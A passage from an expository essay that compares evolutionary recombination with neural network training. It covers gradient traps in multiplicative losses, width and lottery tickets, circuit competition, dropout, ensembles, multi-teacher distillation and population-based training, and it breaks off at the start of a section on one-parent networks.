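In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) rejects MacKay's result and defends a limit he first published in 1995. If a pair has k offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(k/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sex. The limit is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. Worden counts only information that appears in observable traits. For example, a species gains 1 bit when it goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue. He concedes that his proof is not rigorous.

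MacKay attributes the disagreement to Worden's assumption that an organism's genes fix its chance of having children, whereas in MacKay's model that chance depends on competition. Worden thinks this difference matters little. His main objection is that real fitness should be at least a product of many terms rather than a sum, because a protein folds properly only if many DNA letters suit one another, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes fails. He adds that good alleles also take many generations to arise.

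The objection about products is weaker than it looks, because selection in MacKay's model uses only the ranking of genomes. If every bad bit multiplied fitness by 0.99 instead of subtracting 1, the ranking would be the same, so the result would not change. The objection is much stronger where a single failure is fatal, or where a letter is good only in combination with certain others.

MacKay also simulated a fitness function with interactions between pairs of bits. Worden accepts that fitness still rose quickly, but considers a sum over pairs to be nearly additive. Andrews and Salzberg (2004), in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, analyzed a similar function, in which a pair of bits scores 1 if it is 00 or 11 and 0 otherwise. Their equations show how recombination can lower fitness even with this function. If half the population has 00 at some position and half has 11, every pair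 there scores 1, but after one round of free mixing only half of them do. Recombination stops breaking up matching pairs only once either 00 or 11 has taken over the population.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain why the estimates differ so much. They measure information by how much selection changes the likely outcomes of evolution compared with chance alone. They prove that a population gains at most kNC bits per generation, where N is its size, C measures how much fitness varies within it, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation.

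Earlier limits, including Worden's, were about N times lower because they came from models without chance. Hledík and colleagues show that such limits apply to strong selection on single loci, and that weak selection on many loci can accumulate far more information for the same variation in fitness. They doubt that human evolution came close to 600 bits per generation, since some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier changes. But a limit of about 1 bit does not hold in general. A large gain from sex is plausible for traits that depend on many small, nearly independent effects, but much less plausible for new structures that need a particular set of changes.

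### What a gradient supplies

A gradient contains one number for every weight. Suppose the target for each of 1,000 weights is either 1 or −1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared distances from the targets. If the weights start at 0, the signs in a single gradient reveal all 1,000 targets. Comparing two networks shows only which has the lower loss. That is at most 1 bit of information, so a search by comparisons needs about 1,000 of them even if each gives a full bit. MacKay's sexual population of 1,000 needed about 80 generations and some 160,000 children for a similar task.

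This is the most favourable case for the gradient. In real training, the slopes for different weights are partly redundant, and a gradient cannot contain more information about the task than the batch it comes from. But for changes that help independently, a single run loses nothing by lacking a second network to mix with, and it gets a much richer signal than selection does.

All of this information is about the slope at one point. If a useful change has no effect until other changes are in place, its slope is zero, however precisely the run computes it.

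### Three weights that must work together

A small example shows how this can trap a run. Let the loss be

L = (1 − abc)² + 0.1(a² + b² + c²)

where a, b and c are three weights. The first part is small only when their product is near 1, so all three must be present. The second part is a penalty on large weights, a common addition to training losses. The slope for a is

−2bc(1 − abc) + 0.2a

and those for b and c have the same form. When b and c are both zero, raising a does nothing for the product and only adds to the penalty.

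The best solution with positive weights has all three at about 0.964, where the loss is 0.29. If we set each weight to either 0 or 0.964, we can treat the settings as genotypes:

| Weights (a, b, c) | Loss | Result of gradient descent from there |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | Stays there |
| (0, 0, 0.964) | 1.09 | Returns to (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.964, 0.964, 0) | 1.19 | Reaches the minimum at 0.29 |
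| (0.964, 0.964, 0.964) | 0.29 | Stays there |

Gradient descent that starts with all three weights at zero stays there, because every slope is zero. It also returns to zero after a small displacement. If the three weights rise together, the loss climbs to 1.001 when each is about 0.1 before it falls. A run that follows the slope exactly will not cross this barrier, even though it is only 0.001 high. Without the penalty, zero would lie on a plateau instead of at a local minimum. Weights that started at 0.01 would then grow slowly and reach the solution in about 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

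Suppose a population contains the networks (0.964, 0.964, 0) and (0, 0, 0.964). An offspring that takes a and b from the first parent and c from the second has a loss of 0.29 before any gradient steps. If each weight comes from either parent at random, this happens one time in eight. Averaging the parents instead gives about (0.482, 0.482, 0.482), with a loss of 0.86. This loss is still high, but the network is now on the far side of the barrier, and gradient descent reaches the minimum from there.

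Recombination is not strictly necessary with these parents, because one of them can reach the minimum alone. With a and b in place, the slope for c is −1.86, so gradient descent quickly increases c. A fairer test uses four weights, with a loss of (1 − abcd)² plus the same kind of penalty. Each parent has a different pair of weights at about 0.972 and the other two at zero. Both have a loss of 1.19, and neither can reach the solution alone, because gradient descent shrinks all their weights to zero. Exchanging parts gives a loss of 0.39, the lowest possible. Averaging gives 0.99, from which gradient descent again reaches the minimum.

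The population must still keep those parents long enough to combine them. Both are worse than a network with all its weights at zero, so a search that keeps only the best candidates would discard them, and gradient descent would undo them. The single mutants in the two-locus valley have the same problem.

The parts must also match. In the three-weight example, (−0.964, −0.964, 0.964) is as good as the all-positive solution, because the two minus signs cancel. But the average of these two solutions is (0, 0, 0.964), which has a loss of 1.09, and gradient descent from there leads back to zero. Exchanging parts can fail too. Joining (0.964, −0.964, 0) with (0, 0, 0.964) gives (0.964, −0.964, 0.964), which has a negative product and a loss of 3.87.

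### Noise and other starting points

Random noise could carry a single run over the barrier. With a learning rate of 0.1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every slope, the run would escape after very roughly a thousand steps, by the standard formula for escape over a barrier. With half that standard deviation, it would take about half a million steps. This kind of escape is more like genetic drift in a small population than tunnelling in a large one, because the only copy of the network has to get worse before it can improve.

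The ordinary noise of SGD would not have this effect at zero. If each example affects the loss only through the product abc, then its slope for a contains the factor bc, which is zero there. Every batch therefore gives a gradient of zero, and the weights would need noise from another source to escape, such as random numbers added to them. Close to zero, the noise of SGD is very small for the same reason.

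A different starting point can avoid the trap. Gradient descent reaches the minimum from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) but returns to zero from (0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The signs of the starting values matter as well as their sizes. A run from (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) returns to zero, but from (0.8, −0.3, 0.8) the slope pushes b above zero while a and c are still large, and the run reaches the minimum.

Engineers normally start a network's weights at random values, so a trap at exactly zero is easy to avoid. But a run might also have to assemble parts late in training, when its earlier steps have already determined its current weights. Restarting from other random weights would give it another chance but would discard everything else it had learned. A wide network may not need to restart, because it contains many groups of weights that could serve as a, b and c, each with its own starting values.

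## Whether one wide network acts as a population

A wide network has many units in each layer, and one reply to the objection from mixing is that its groups of weights serve as a population. If they do, a training run already contains many candidate solutions, and one badly placed group cannot trap the run.

### How width improves the odds

Suppose a network contains m independent groups like the three weights a, b and c, and each starts past the barrier with probability p. At least one of them does so with probability

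1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If each group succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent with 100 groups and over 99.99 per cent with 1,000. Gradient descent only has to improve a group that started in the right place, so no group has to cross a valley.

The odds are much worse when a solution has many parts. If each part has a one in ten chance of starting in the right range, three parts all do so one time in 1,000, and about 4,600 groups give a 99 per cent chance of success. With ten parts, the same chance requires about 46 billion groups. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) proves a similar result for a single unit by constructing cases in which the chance of starting in a good basin shrinks exponentially with the number of weights that must each start on the right side.

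Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied how network width affects learning on a task whose parts are useful only together. A light has n switches, but only k of them work, and flipping any one of those k turns the light on or off. The network sees random switch settings and has to learn to predict whether the light is on. The settings of fewer than k switches give no information about the light.

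In one version, each unit starts with connections to s random switches. A unit connected to all k working switches needs far fewer examples to identify them. With 50 switches, ten connections per unit and four working switches, about one unit in 1,100 is connected to all four, so 5,000 units give a 99 per cent chance of at least one such unit. With eight working switches, the same chance requires about 55 million units.

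In about 200,000 training runs, wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and steps. The results were similar when units started with connections to every switch, as they normally do. But Edelman and colleagues proved that width does not make the search any smaller. If a network has too few weights, steps and examples for the number of possible sets of switches, gradient descent will probably learn nothing about some of those sets. Extra width can make up for a shortage of steps or examples because a wider network tests more candidates in parallel.

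Width can also remove some traps. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (2018) proves that a class of wide networks has no basins above the lowest possible loss, while many narrower networks do. The theorem uses a strict definition of a basin, so it does not rule out plateaus. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) finds that, once a network is wide enough, each added unit raises the chance of starting near an optimal solution.

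### Lottery tickets

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) popularized the idea that training finds a lucky part of a network. They trained a network, deleted the weights that ended up smallest, reset the rest to their starting values and trained this smaller network alone. They called it a winning ticket if it matched the full network's accuracy within the same number of training steps.

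One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. A ticket with 21 per cent of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38 per cent sooner than the full network. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the small network took 2.5 times as long as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. The starting values therefore mattered as well as the connections.

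Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more such subsets. They called this conjecture untested. Their procedure identifies a subset only after the full network has finished training, so it provides evidence that the subset was well initialized but not whether it had close competitors.

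Later work made the tickets look less like candidates present from the beginning. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) notes that in deeper networks the procedure works only if researchers reset the weights to their values from slightly after the start of training. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) likewise says that such subnetworks are known to exist after the full network has trained briefly, but not in general at random initialization. In these networks, some of what makes a ticket good comes from training all the weights together.

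Other researchers looked for subnetworks that need no training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an untrained image network, Wide ResNet-50, that contains a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller trained network. Theorems also guarantee that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork close to any given target network. These results show only that such subnetworks exist. To find one, researchers have to search for the right weights to delete, which ordinary training does not do.

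Researchers no longer put much hope in lottery tickets as a way to reduce training compute, because finding one usually takes more compute than it saves. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) credits the idea with influencing theories of pruning, but quotes Frankle as saying that people should no longer work on it as a research area.

### Circuits that compete and share parts

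Groups of weights in a network compete because they share a single loss. Suppose the three-weight example has two groups of three weights, and the model's output is the sum of their products. Once the first group reaches its solution, with each weight at 0.964, the output is about 0.90 and little error remains. A second group at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) would have grown if it were alone, but the remaining error pulls it up only weakly, and the penalty on large weights shrinks it toward zero.

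In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) followed this kind of competition in networks that learned clock-like addition, in which totals wrap around at a fixed number. The networks add by arranging the numbers in circles. With 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles, which differ in the order of the numbers, and the random starting weights contain a faint version of each. Usually only three to five remain after training.

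Circles that started stronger were more likely to survive (correlation 0.85). When the researchers greatly strengthened one circle at the start, it survived almost every time. Networks that used more dimensions to represent each number kept more circles. The survivors also depended on one another, since one circle could not solve the task alone but three together brought the loss close to zero.

Similar competition occurs in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyzed two circuits, or groups of weights that carry out a particular computation. One memorizes which word usually follows another. The other, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and copies what came next. The memorizing circuit forms first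 and then reduces the induction head's gradient to a fraction

f + (1 − f)v

of what it would otherwise be, where f is the share of predictions that involve rare words and v is the share of the rest in which the usual pairing fails. If both are 10 per cent, the induction head gets 19 per cent of its normal gradient. It can still form, but later.

In a three-layer transformer, three different induction heads could do the same job, and the starting weights determined which one won. One circuit won only when both its own parts and a component outside it started strong, apparently because the outside component suppressed a competing circuit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tested the importance of timing by slowing only the circuit that generalizes, which shifted the point at which the network switched from memorizing to generalizing.

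Parts of a circuit can remain useful after another circuit replaces it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. It first copied the label that appeared beside a matching character in its input. Later it switched to memorized labels, choosing whichever one was present in the input. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, because both strategies used it. The first strategy could not emerge quickly unless the second was slowly developing alongside it.

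When a lineage in an asexual population is displaced, all its mutations are lost with it, but units in a network don't belong to separate lineages. If three successive layers have 100 units each, there are a million paths that use one unit from each layer, and only 20,000 weights connect those layers. A useful unit in the middle layer lies on 10,000 of the paths, so training can combine it with different units without mating. But the paths are far from independent, so their number can't be used as m in the width calculation.

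### Genes that work with many partners

A network might also imitate a population by testing each of its parts in many combinations. Dropout, a training method, does this, and its inventors took the idea partly from a theory about sex. *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (2008), by Livnat, Papadimitriou and their collaborators, proposes that sex favours alleles that work well in many combinations over alleles that belong to the single best one. On this view, breaking up good combinations is essential to how sex works.

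The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates the theory with two genes that have three alleles each. The table gives the fitness of each pair of alleles.

| Pairs of alleles | Fitness |
|---|---|
| A1B1 and A2B2 | 7 |
| A3B3 | 6 |
| A3 with B1 or B2, and B3 with A1 or A2 | 4 |
| A1B2 and A2B1 | 1 |

In an asexual population, A1B1 and A2B2 take over because they are the fittest. In a sexual population with random mating and all alleles equally common at first, A1 and A2 have an average fitness of 4, while A3 has 4.67, so A3 spreads. B3 spreads for the same reason, and the population ends up as A3B3, with a fitness of 6 instead of 7.

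Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, argue that random mixing makes the existing genomes a fair sample of all possible ones, so an allele that does well in the sample will probably also do well in combinations that have never existed. In one simulation of 2,000 organisms with 16 loci, selection tested only 4.3 per cent of the possible genotypes. An allele whose average fitness across all genotypes was about 1 per cent higher than its rival's still increased more than the rival in 58 per cent of trials. With an advantage of 8 per cent or more, and without random drift, it did so in at least 98 per cent.

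The simulations cover a single generation without new mutations, so they do not establish how much this effect contributes to long-term evolution. The biologist Sean Rice told the Simons Foundation that sex probably also helps by producing new combinations faster than mutation does, and that the two effects would be hard to separate.

### Dropout

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the method as follows:

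1. For each training example, keep each hidden unit with probability p, often 0.5, and temporarily remove the others.
2. Compute the output and the gradient using only the remaining "thinned" network.
3. Average the gradients over the batch and update the weights, which all the thinned networks share.
4. After training, use every unit but multiply its outgoing weights by p, which keeps its average contribution the same.

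Srivastava and colleagues reasoned that a gene in a sexual species cannot rely on a large set of partners, so it has to be useful alone or with a few others. Dropout puts each unit in the same position. They also drew an analogy to conspiracies, in which ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. If dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.5, five particular units are all present in one example in 32 on average, but fifty are all present in only about one in 10¹⁵.

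Dropout therefore resembles recombination in its drawbacks as well as its benefits. It favours units that help in many contexts and discourages solutions that need many particular units at once. If a, b and c belonged to three separate units, all three would be present in only one example in eight.

The thinned networks produced by dropout lack separate ancestry. A network with 20 hidden units has over a million thinned versions, but any two that include the same unit use the same weights for it. In a sexual population, different genomes can carry different alleles at the same locus, each with its own history, and recombination can bring together improvements from those histories. Dropout varies only which units are present, so it cannot pool improvements from different lineages.

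*Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reports that dropout has largely disappeared from the main training of leading large language models, and that Google's PaLM used it only in later fine-tuning. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) found that models of up to 1.4 billion weights that saw each text once did better without it. The usual explanation, which *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) gives, is that huge amounts of data already prevent the overfitting that dropout was meant to reduce. Varied data may also test units in many contexts, because different inputs activate different units.

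### Variety that runs out

Natural selection compares whole organisms, so it can favor a better genome while that genome is still rare. A circuit has no score of its own, and its gradient depends on the error that the other circuits leave. A circuit that would eventually perform better than a rival can therefore receive little gradient once the rival has removed most of the error.

Most of the variety among a network's circuits also comes from its random starting weights, and training can use up that variety. In the example with two groups, the losing group's weights fall from 0.2 to 0.01 in about 160 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. If the task then changed so that a second product became useful, the group would be stuck on the wrong side of the barrier. New mutations or migrants can bring a lost allele back into a natural population, but an ordinary training run has no outside source of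 weights.

A weakened circuit can sometimes recover. Ding and colleagues found that circles which started with almost no strength occasionally grew and survived, but could not explain why. Without a penalty on large weights, unused groups may also stay close to their starting values and remain available. But the width calculation assumes m fresh random starts, and far fewer may remain after long training. Width therefore works well against traps at the start of training, but less well when a run has to assemble new parts late.

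## Ensembles and distillation: combining separate runs through their outputs

The circuits in a wide network share one random start and compete to reduce the same error. Networks trained in separate runs have their own starting weights, and when one reduces its error, the others' gradients don't shrink. Researchers can average the trained networks' outputs or train a new network to reproduce them.

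### Why averaging helps

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained on the whole dataset. Their training runs differ only in the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. To classify an image, each network assigns a probability to every label, and the ensemble averages these probabilities across the networks.

Suppose two networks have to label two photographs of cats as "cat" or "dog". The error is the squared difference from the right answer, summed over both labels.

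| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat", first photograph | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Probability of "cat", second photograph | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Average error | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.245 |

Each network gets one of the two photographs wrong, but the ensemble gets both right. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reduction in this kind of error (here 0.125) always equals the variance of the members' predictions. Networks that made identical predictions would therefore gain nothing from averaging. This reduction is relative to the members' average error, so a single good member can still beat the ensemble.

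### How much separate runs differ

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to find out where this variance comes from. They measured disagreement as the fraction of test images two networks labelled differently. Less accurate networks have more room to disagree, so in some comparisons the researchers divided this fraction by the error rate.

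Versions of a network saved at different points in one run gave largely the same labels. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more, even when they were about equally accurate. Altering a trained network's weights in several ways also left its predictions close to the original's. On photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never trained on, a standard measure of divergence between predictions was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 within a single run.

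Checkpoints from one run are therefore a poor substitute for a population, but separate runs are not fully independent either. If two classifiers were each 90 per cent accurate on a task with ten classes, and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 19 per cent of images. Fort and colleagues found less disagreement than this kind of calculation predicts, so their networks shared some mistakes.

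### Ensembles compared with larger networks

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as one of its members. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives five members as a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that. The same resources could instead go into a single larger network. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small image classifiers with one wider network and found nearly the same error. Both methods also tended to improve predictions on the same images, so the ensemble's diversity did not seem to provide any benefit that extra size could not.

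Ensembles have a clearer advantage when data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They extrapolated from their results that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each already had a lower loss than that. The estimated limit was 3.27 as the number of these models grew, and 3.17 as both the number and the size of the models grew. The advantage depends on the members being large enough, since the estimated limit for ensembles of models with 150 million weights was worse than 3.43.

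Later results agree. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), ensembles of four language models had losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than wider or deeper single models trained on the same text. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), a pair of models did better than a single model about twice the size of each when all three had the same amount of data. The advantage nearly disappeared when the larger model had more data. Combining separate runs thus gets more out of limited data, though a single run can get much of the same benefit from fresh data.

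### Diversity without inheritance

An ensemble resembles a population whose members never have offspring. Every network starts from random weights, so if one finds a useful feature, the others can't build on it unless they find it themselves. Abe and colleagues mention this independence as a practical advantage, because all the members can train at the same time.

In the example with three weights, the networks (0.964, 0.964, 0) and (0, 0, 0.964) could form a complete solution by exchanging weights. Averaging their outputs still gives zero, because each output is the product of the network's three weights and each network has at least one weight at zero. If one run in five found the complete solution, its output would be about 0.90, but the ensemble's would be 0.18. Developers could keep the successful run and discard the rest, which is selection without recombination.

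Networks can also exchange information before the final output. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, combined networks that outline organs and growths in medical images, each trained on a different institution's data. They froze the original weights and trained small connecting layers to translate one network's internal features into another's, then averaged the features partway through. This recovered much of the accuracy that an ordinary ensemble lost on each institution's own data, and still generalized better than the separate networks. The method joins parts of two networks only after both have finished training.

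*q0* (2026) instead adds inheritance by saving a series of language models from one run and training each partly on the outputs of the one before. Later models can build on earlier ones, but they form a single lineage, so there are no separately discovered improvements to combine.

### Distillation and the multi-view theory

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more others, the teachers. An ordinary label for a photograph might be "cat". An ensemble's output might be 90 per cent cat and 10 per cent car, and the student is trained to match both numbers. If training succeeds, the student makes predictions similar to the ensemble's, and only one network has to be run.

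Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, asked how a student can learn things from an ensemble's outputs that it would not learn from ordinary labels on the same images. Their explanation is that the data is "multi-view", meaning that most objects can be recognized in more than one way. A car, for example, can often be recognized by its wheels, headlights or windows alone.

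In their simplest example, there are two classes with two features each. In 80 per cent of the images both features of the right class are visible, and in the other 20 per cent only one is. Training a single network then goes as follows:

1. For each class, the network quickly learns whichever feature its starting weights happen to favour. This classifies 90 per cent of the training images correctly.
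2. Those images now contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Too few are left to teach the network the second feature.
3. The network memorizes the remaining 10 per cent from accidental details. It reaches 100 per cent accuracy on the training images but only 90 per cent on new ones.

Another run has an even chance of learning the other feature. The chance that five networks all learn the same feature for a given class is one in 16, so the ensemble usually has both.

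The student learns the features it is missing from the small probabilities that the ensemble assigns to wrong labels. A car's headlight may look slightly like a cat's eye. If some of the teachers recognize cats by their eyes, the ensemble gives that car a small probability of being a cat. A student that recognizes cats only by their ears cannot reproduce this probability, so training pushes it to detect eyes too, even though it already labels the car correctly.

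Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens in certain two-layer networks trained on data with this structure. The ensemble and its student each have at most about a fiftieth of a single network's error. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested larger networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Network design | One network | Ensemble of ten | Ten trained as one | Student of the ensemble | Student of one network |
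|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 83.8 | 83.6 |

For the fourth column, the researchers added the networks' outputs and trained the sum as a single large network. Memory limits allowed only four networks for ResNet-28-10. Training them jointly lost all or nearly all of the ensemble's advantage, although there were just as many weights. Competition between circuits in a wide network would have this effect.

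The students kept between 40 and 72 per cent of the ensemble's gain. But a student taught by just one network of its own design did almost as well, and the other nine teachers added less than a percentage point. On the multi-view account, learning from one teacher is still pooling, because the student's own random start favours some features and its teacher supplies others.

Two further experiments support the theory. In one, ensembles gave no consistent benefit on artificial data without multiple views. In the other, each ResNet-28-2 received only an eighth of the channels from an earlier layer, and the accuracy of single networks fell from 76 to 69 per cent, while that of their ensemble fell only from 80 to 78.

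Distillation also makes models less diverse. With ResNet-28-2, an ensemble of ten distilled students gained only 1.4 points over a single student, compared with a gain of 4.7 for an ensemble of the original networks. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight language models, then trained a new model, the same size as each member, on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. However, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that, as more models are added, ensembles of models taught by a single earlier copy approach no lower loss than ensembles of ordinary models.

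### Training specialists and combining them

The networks in these ensembles differ by chance. Several laboratories now create differences deliberately by training specialist language models, which they then distill into one general model. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes specialists in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, whose answers became training data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports twelve.

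The 2026 models use a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, give the steps:

1. Train a language model on examples from every domain.
2. Copy it once per domain, and train each copy by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, in that domain alone.
3. Start the student from the model in step 1 and have it answer prompts from all the domains.
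4. Have the specialist in each prompt's domain assign a probability to every token of the student's answer, and adjust the student toward those probabilities.

For example, if the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the training signal is log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69, and the student becomes more likely to produce that token. If the specialist's probability is lower than the student's, the signal is negative. The student learns from its own answers, so it also gets feedback on situations its mistakes lead to.

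Ma and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning on all three of their domains at once, starting from the same model. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Before | Specialist | Distilled student | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME25) | 45.4 | 54.8 | 51.5 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics (AIME26) | 54.5 | 63.7 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 42.7 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
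| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 35.8 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 48.8 |

Averaged over the domains, the student achieved 94 per cent of the specialists' gains, and joint training achieved 88 per cent. In Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2-Flash, the student beat its teachers on five of seven tests and scored 2.2 and 0.8 points below them on the other two. This is good evidence that a student can combine what separate specialists learned, but a single run trained on everything achieved most of the same gain without separate lineages.

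Other results are less favourable. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates until the researchers rescaled it. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) found that ordinary multi-teacher distillation levelled off near the specialists' average, while joint training ended about 3 points above it. A variant that also checked whether the student's answers were correct beat each specialist on that specialist's own task.

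Distillation can also partly separate useful changes from harmful ones. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained specialists on narrow sets of mathematics problems, which lowered their scores on harder competition problems by 11.4 points on average. The students distilled from them kept 97 per cent of the specialists' scores on the easier tests and lost 8.6 points on the harder ones.

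### Skills that have to work together

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a student could combine skills learned from separate prompts. For example, they taught one student to write code and to work with long documents, then tested it on code in long documents. The student improved on each skill alone, but on the combined task it scored 44 per cent, the same as before training. Its two teachers scored 50 and 58 per cent. Across three such pairs of skills, students were 18 to 24 per cent below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

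Joint training left a slightly larger gap on average, so the cause is not specific to distillation. The teachers were also general models that could already do the combined tasks better than the student. The experiment therefore tested whether the student would acquire a combination that a teacher already had, when no training prompt required it.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers was more encouraging. They trained three-layer transformers on two arithmetic operations, A and B, each alone and repeated, but never on A followed by B or the reverse. The distilled students solved roughly 80 to 90 per cent of these mixed problems. Joint training eventually did better, and direct training on the mixed problems reached 100 per cent.

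In all of these tests, each skill was useful alone, so training rewarded a specialist for learning it. The parts needed to cross a fitness valley aren't useful alone, and distillation can't transfer a part that doesn't affect the teacher's outputs. A student of a teacher with weights (0.964, 0.964, 0) would learn only to output zero, and that output doesn't show that two of the three weights are in place. Recombination copies the genome itself, so it can pass on a variant that has no effect yet.

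### Costs and second rounds

Ma and colleagues' student model came close to its specialists' performance after about 25,000 training samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. The student's figures exclude the specialists' own training, which took about as many samples as joint training, so distillation used more samples in total. But teams could develop the specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain did not force the others to restart.

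Running the teachers adds little computation per prompt, because only one of them scores each answer, but fitting them in memory can be a problem. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion weights each and do not all fit in the processors' memory at once, so the system keeps one loaded and swaps in the others as needed.

The teachers also have to suit the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a larger, more capable model of different origin, the student's score on AIME26 fell to 51.6 per cent, below its starting point. With another version of the training signal, it fell to 0.4 per cent. Unrelated teachers do not always cause this, since Wang and colleagues successfully taught a small model with a larger one from the same family.

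Repeated distillation can supply the inheritance that an ensemble lacks. Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the distilled student, so each began with what the student had learned from all the first specialists. The new instruction specialist scored 81.5 per cent on IFBench, compared with 78.4 for the first, and the student scored 79.8 after a second distillation. Some of this gain may come from longer training. The cycle resembles the yeast experiment in which lineages evolved separately and mated every 90 generations, except that the student copies its teachers' behaviour and receives none of their weights.

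## Population-based training and evolution strategies: selection among networks that inherit

Distillation passes on a network's behaviour. Population-based training (PBT) passes on the weights themselves, including any parts that do not yet affect the output. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to adjust hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate. One common version works like this:

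```
start N networks with random weights and random settings
for each network, in parallel, until training ends:
    train it by gradient descent for a while, using its settings
    evaluate it
    if it is in the worst fifth of the population:
        copy the weights and settings of a random network in the best fifth
        multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random
return the best network
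```

Jaderberg and colleagues tried population-based training (PBT) on five kinds of task. For the games, they compared it with the same number of networks trained separately, each with randomly chosen settings. For translation and images, they compared it with runs that used carefully tuned settings.

| Task | Networks | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels of a 3D game (human = 100) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
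| Four Atari games (human = 100) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games (human = 100) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Generating small images (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The benefit depended on the size of the population. With 10 networks, PBT scored slightly below separate training in Ms. Pac-Man (5,509 against 5,635), but with 80 it scored far higher (9,001 against 6,506). The benefit also depended on copying weights and settings together. On four levels of the 3D game, the full method beat separate training every time, while copying only the weights helped on two and hurt on two.

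### One parent per network

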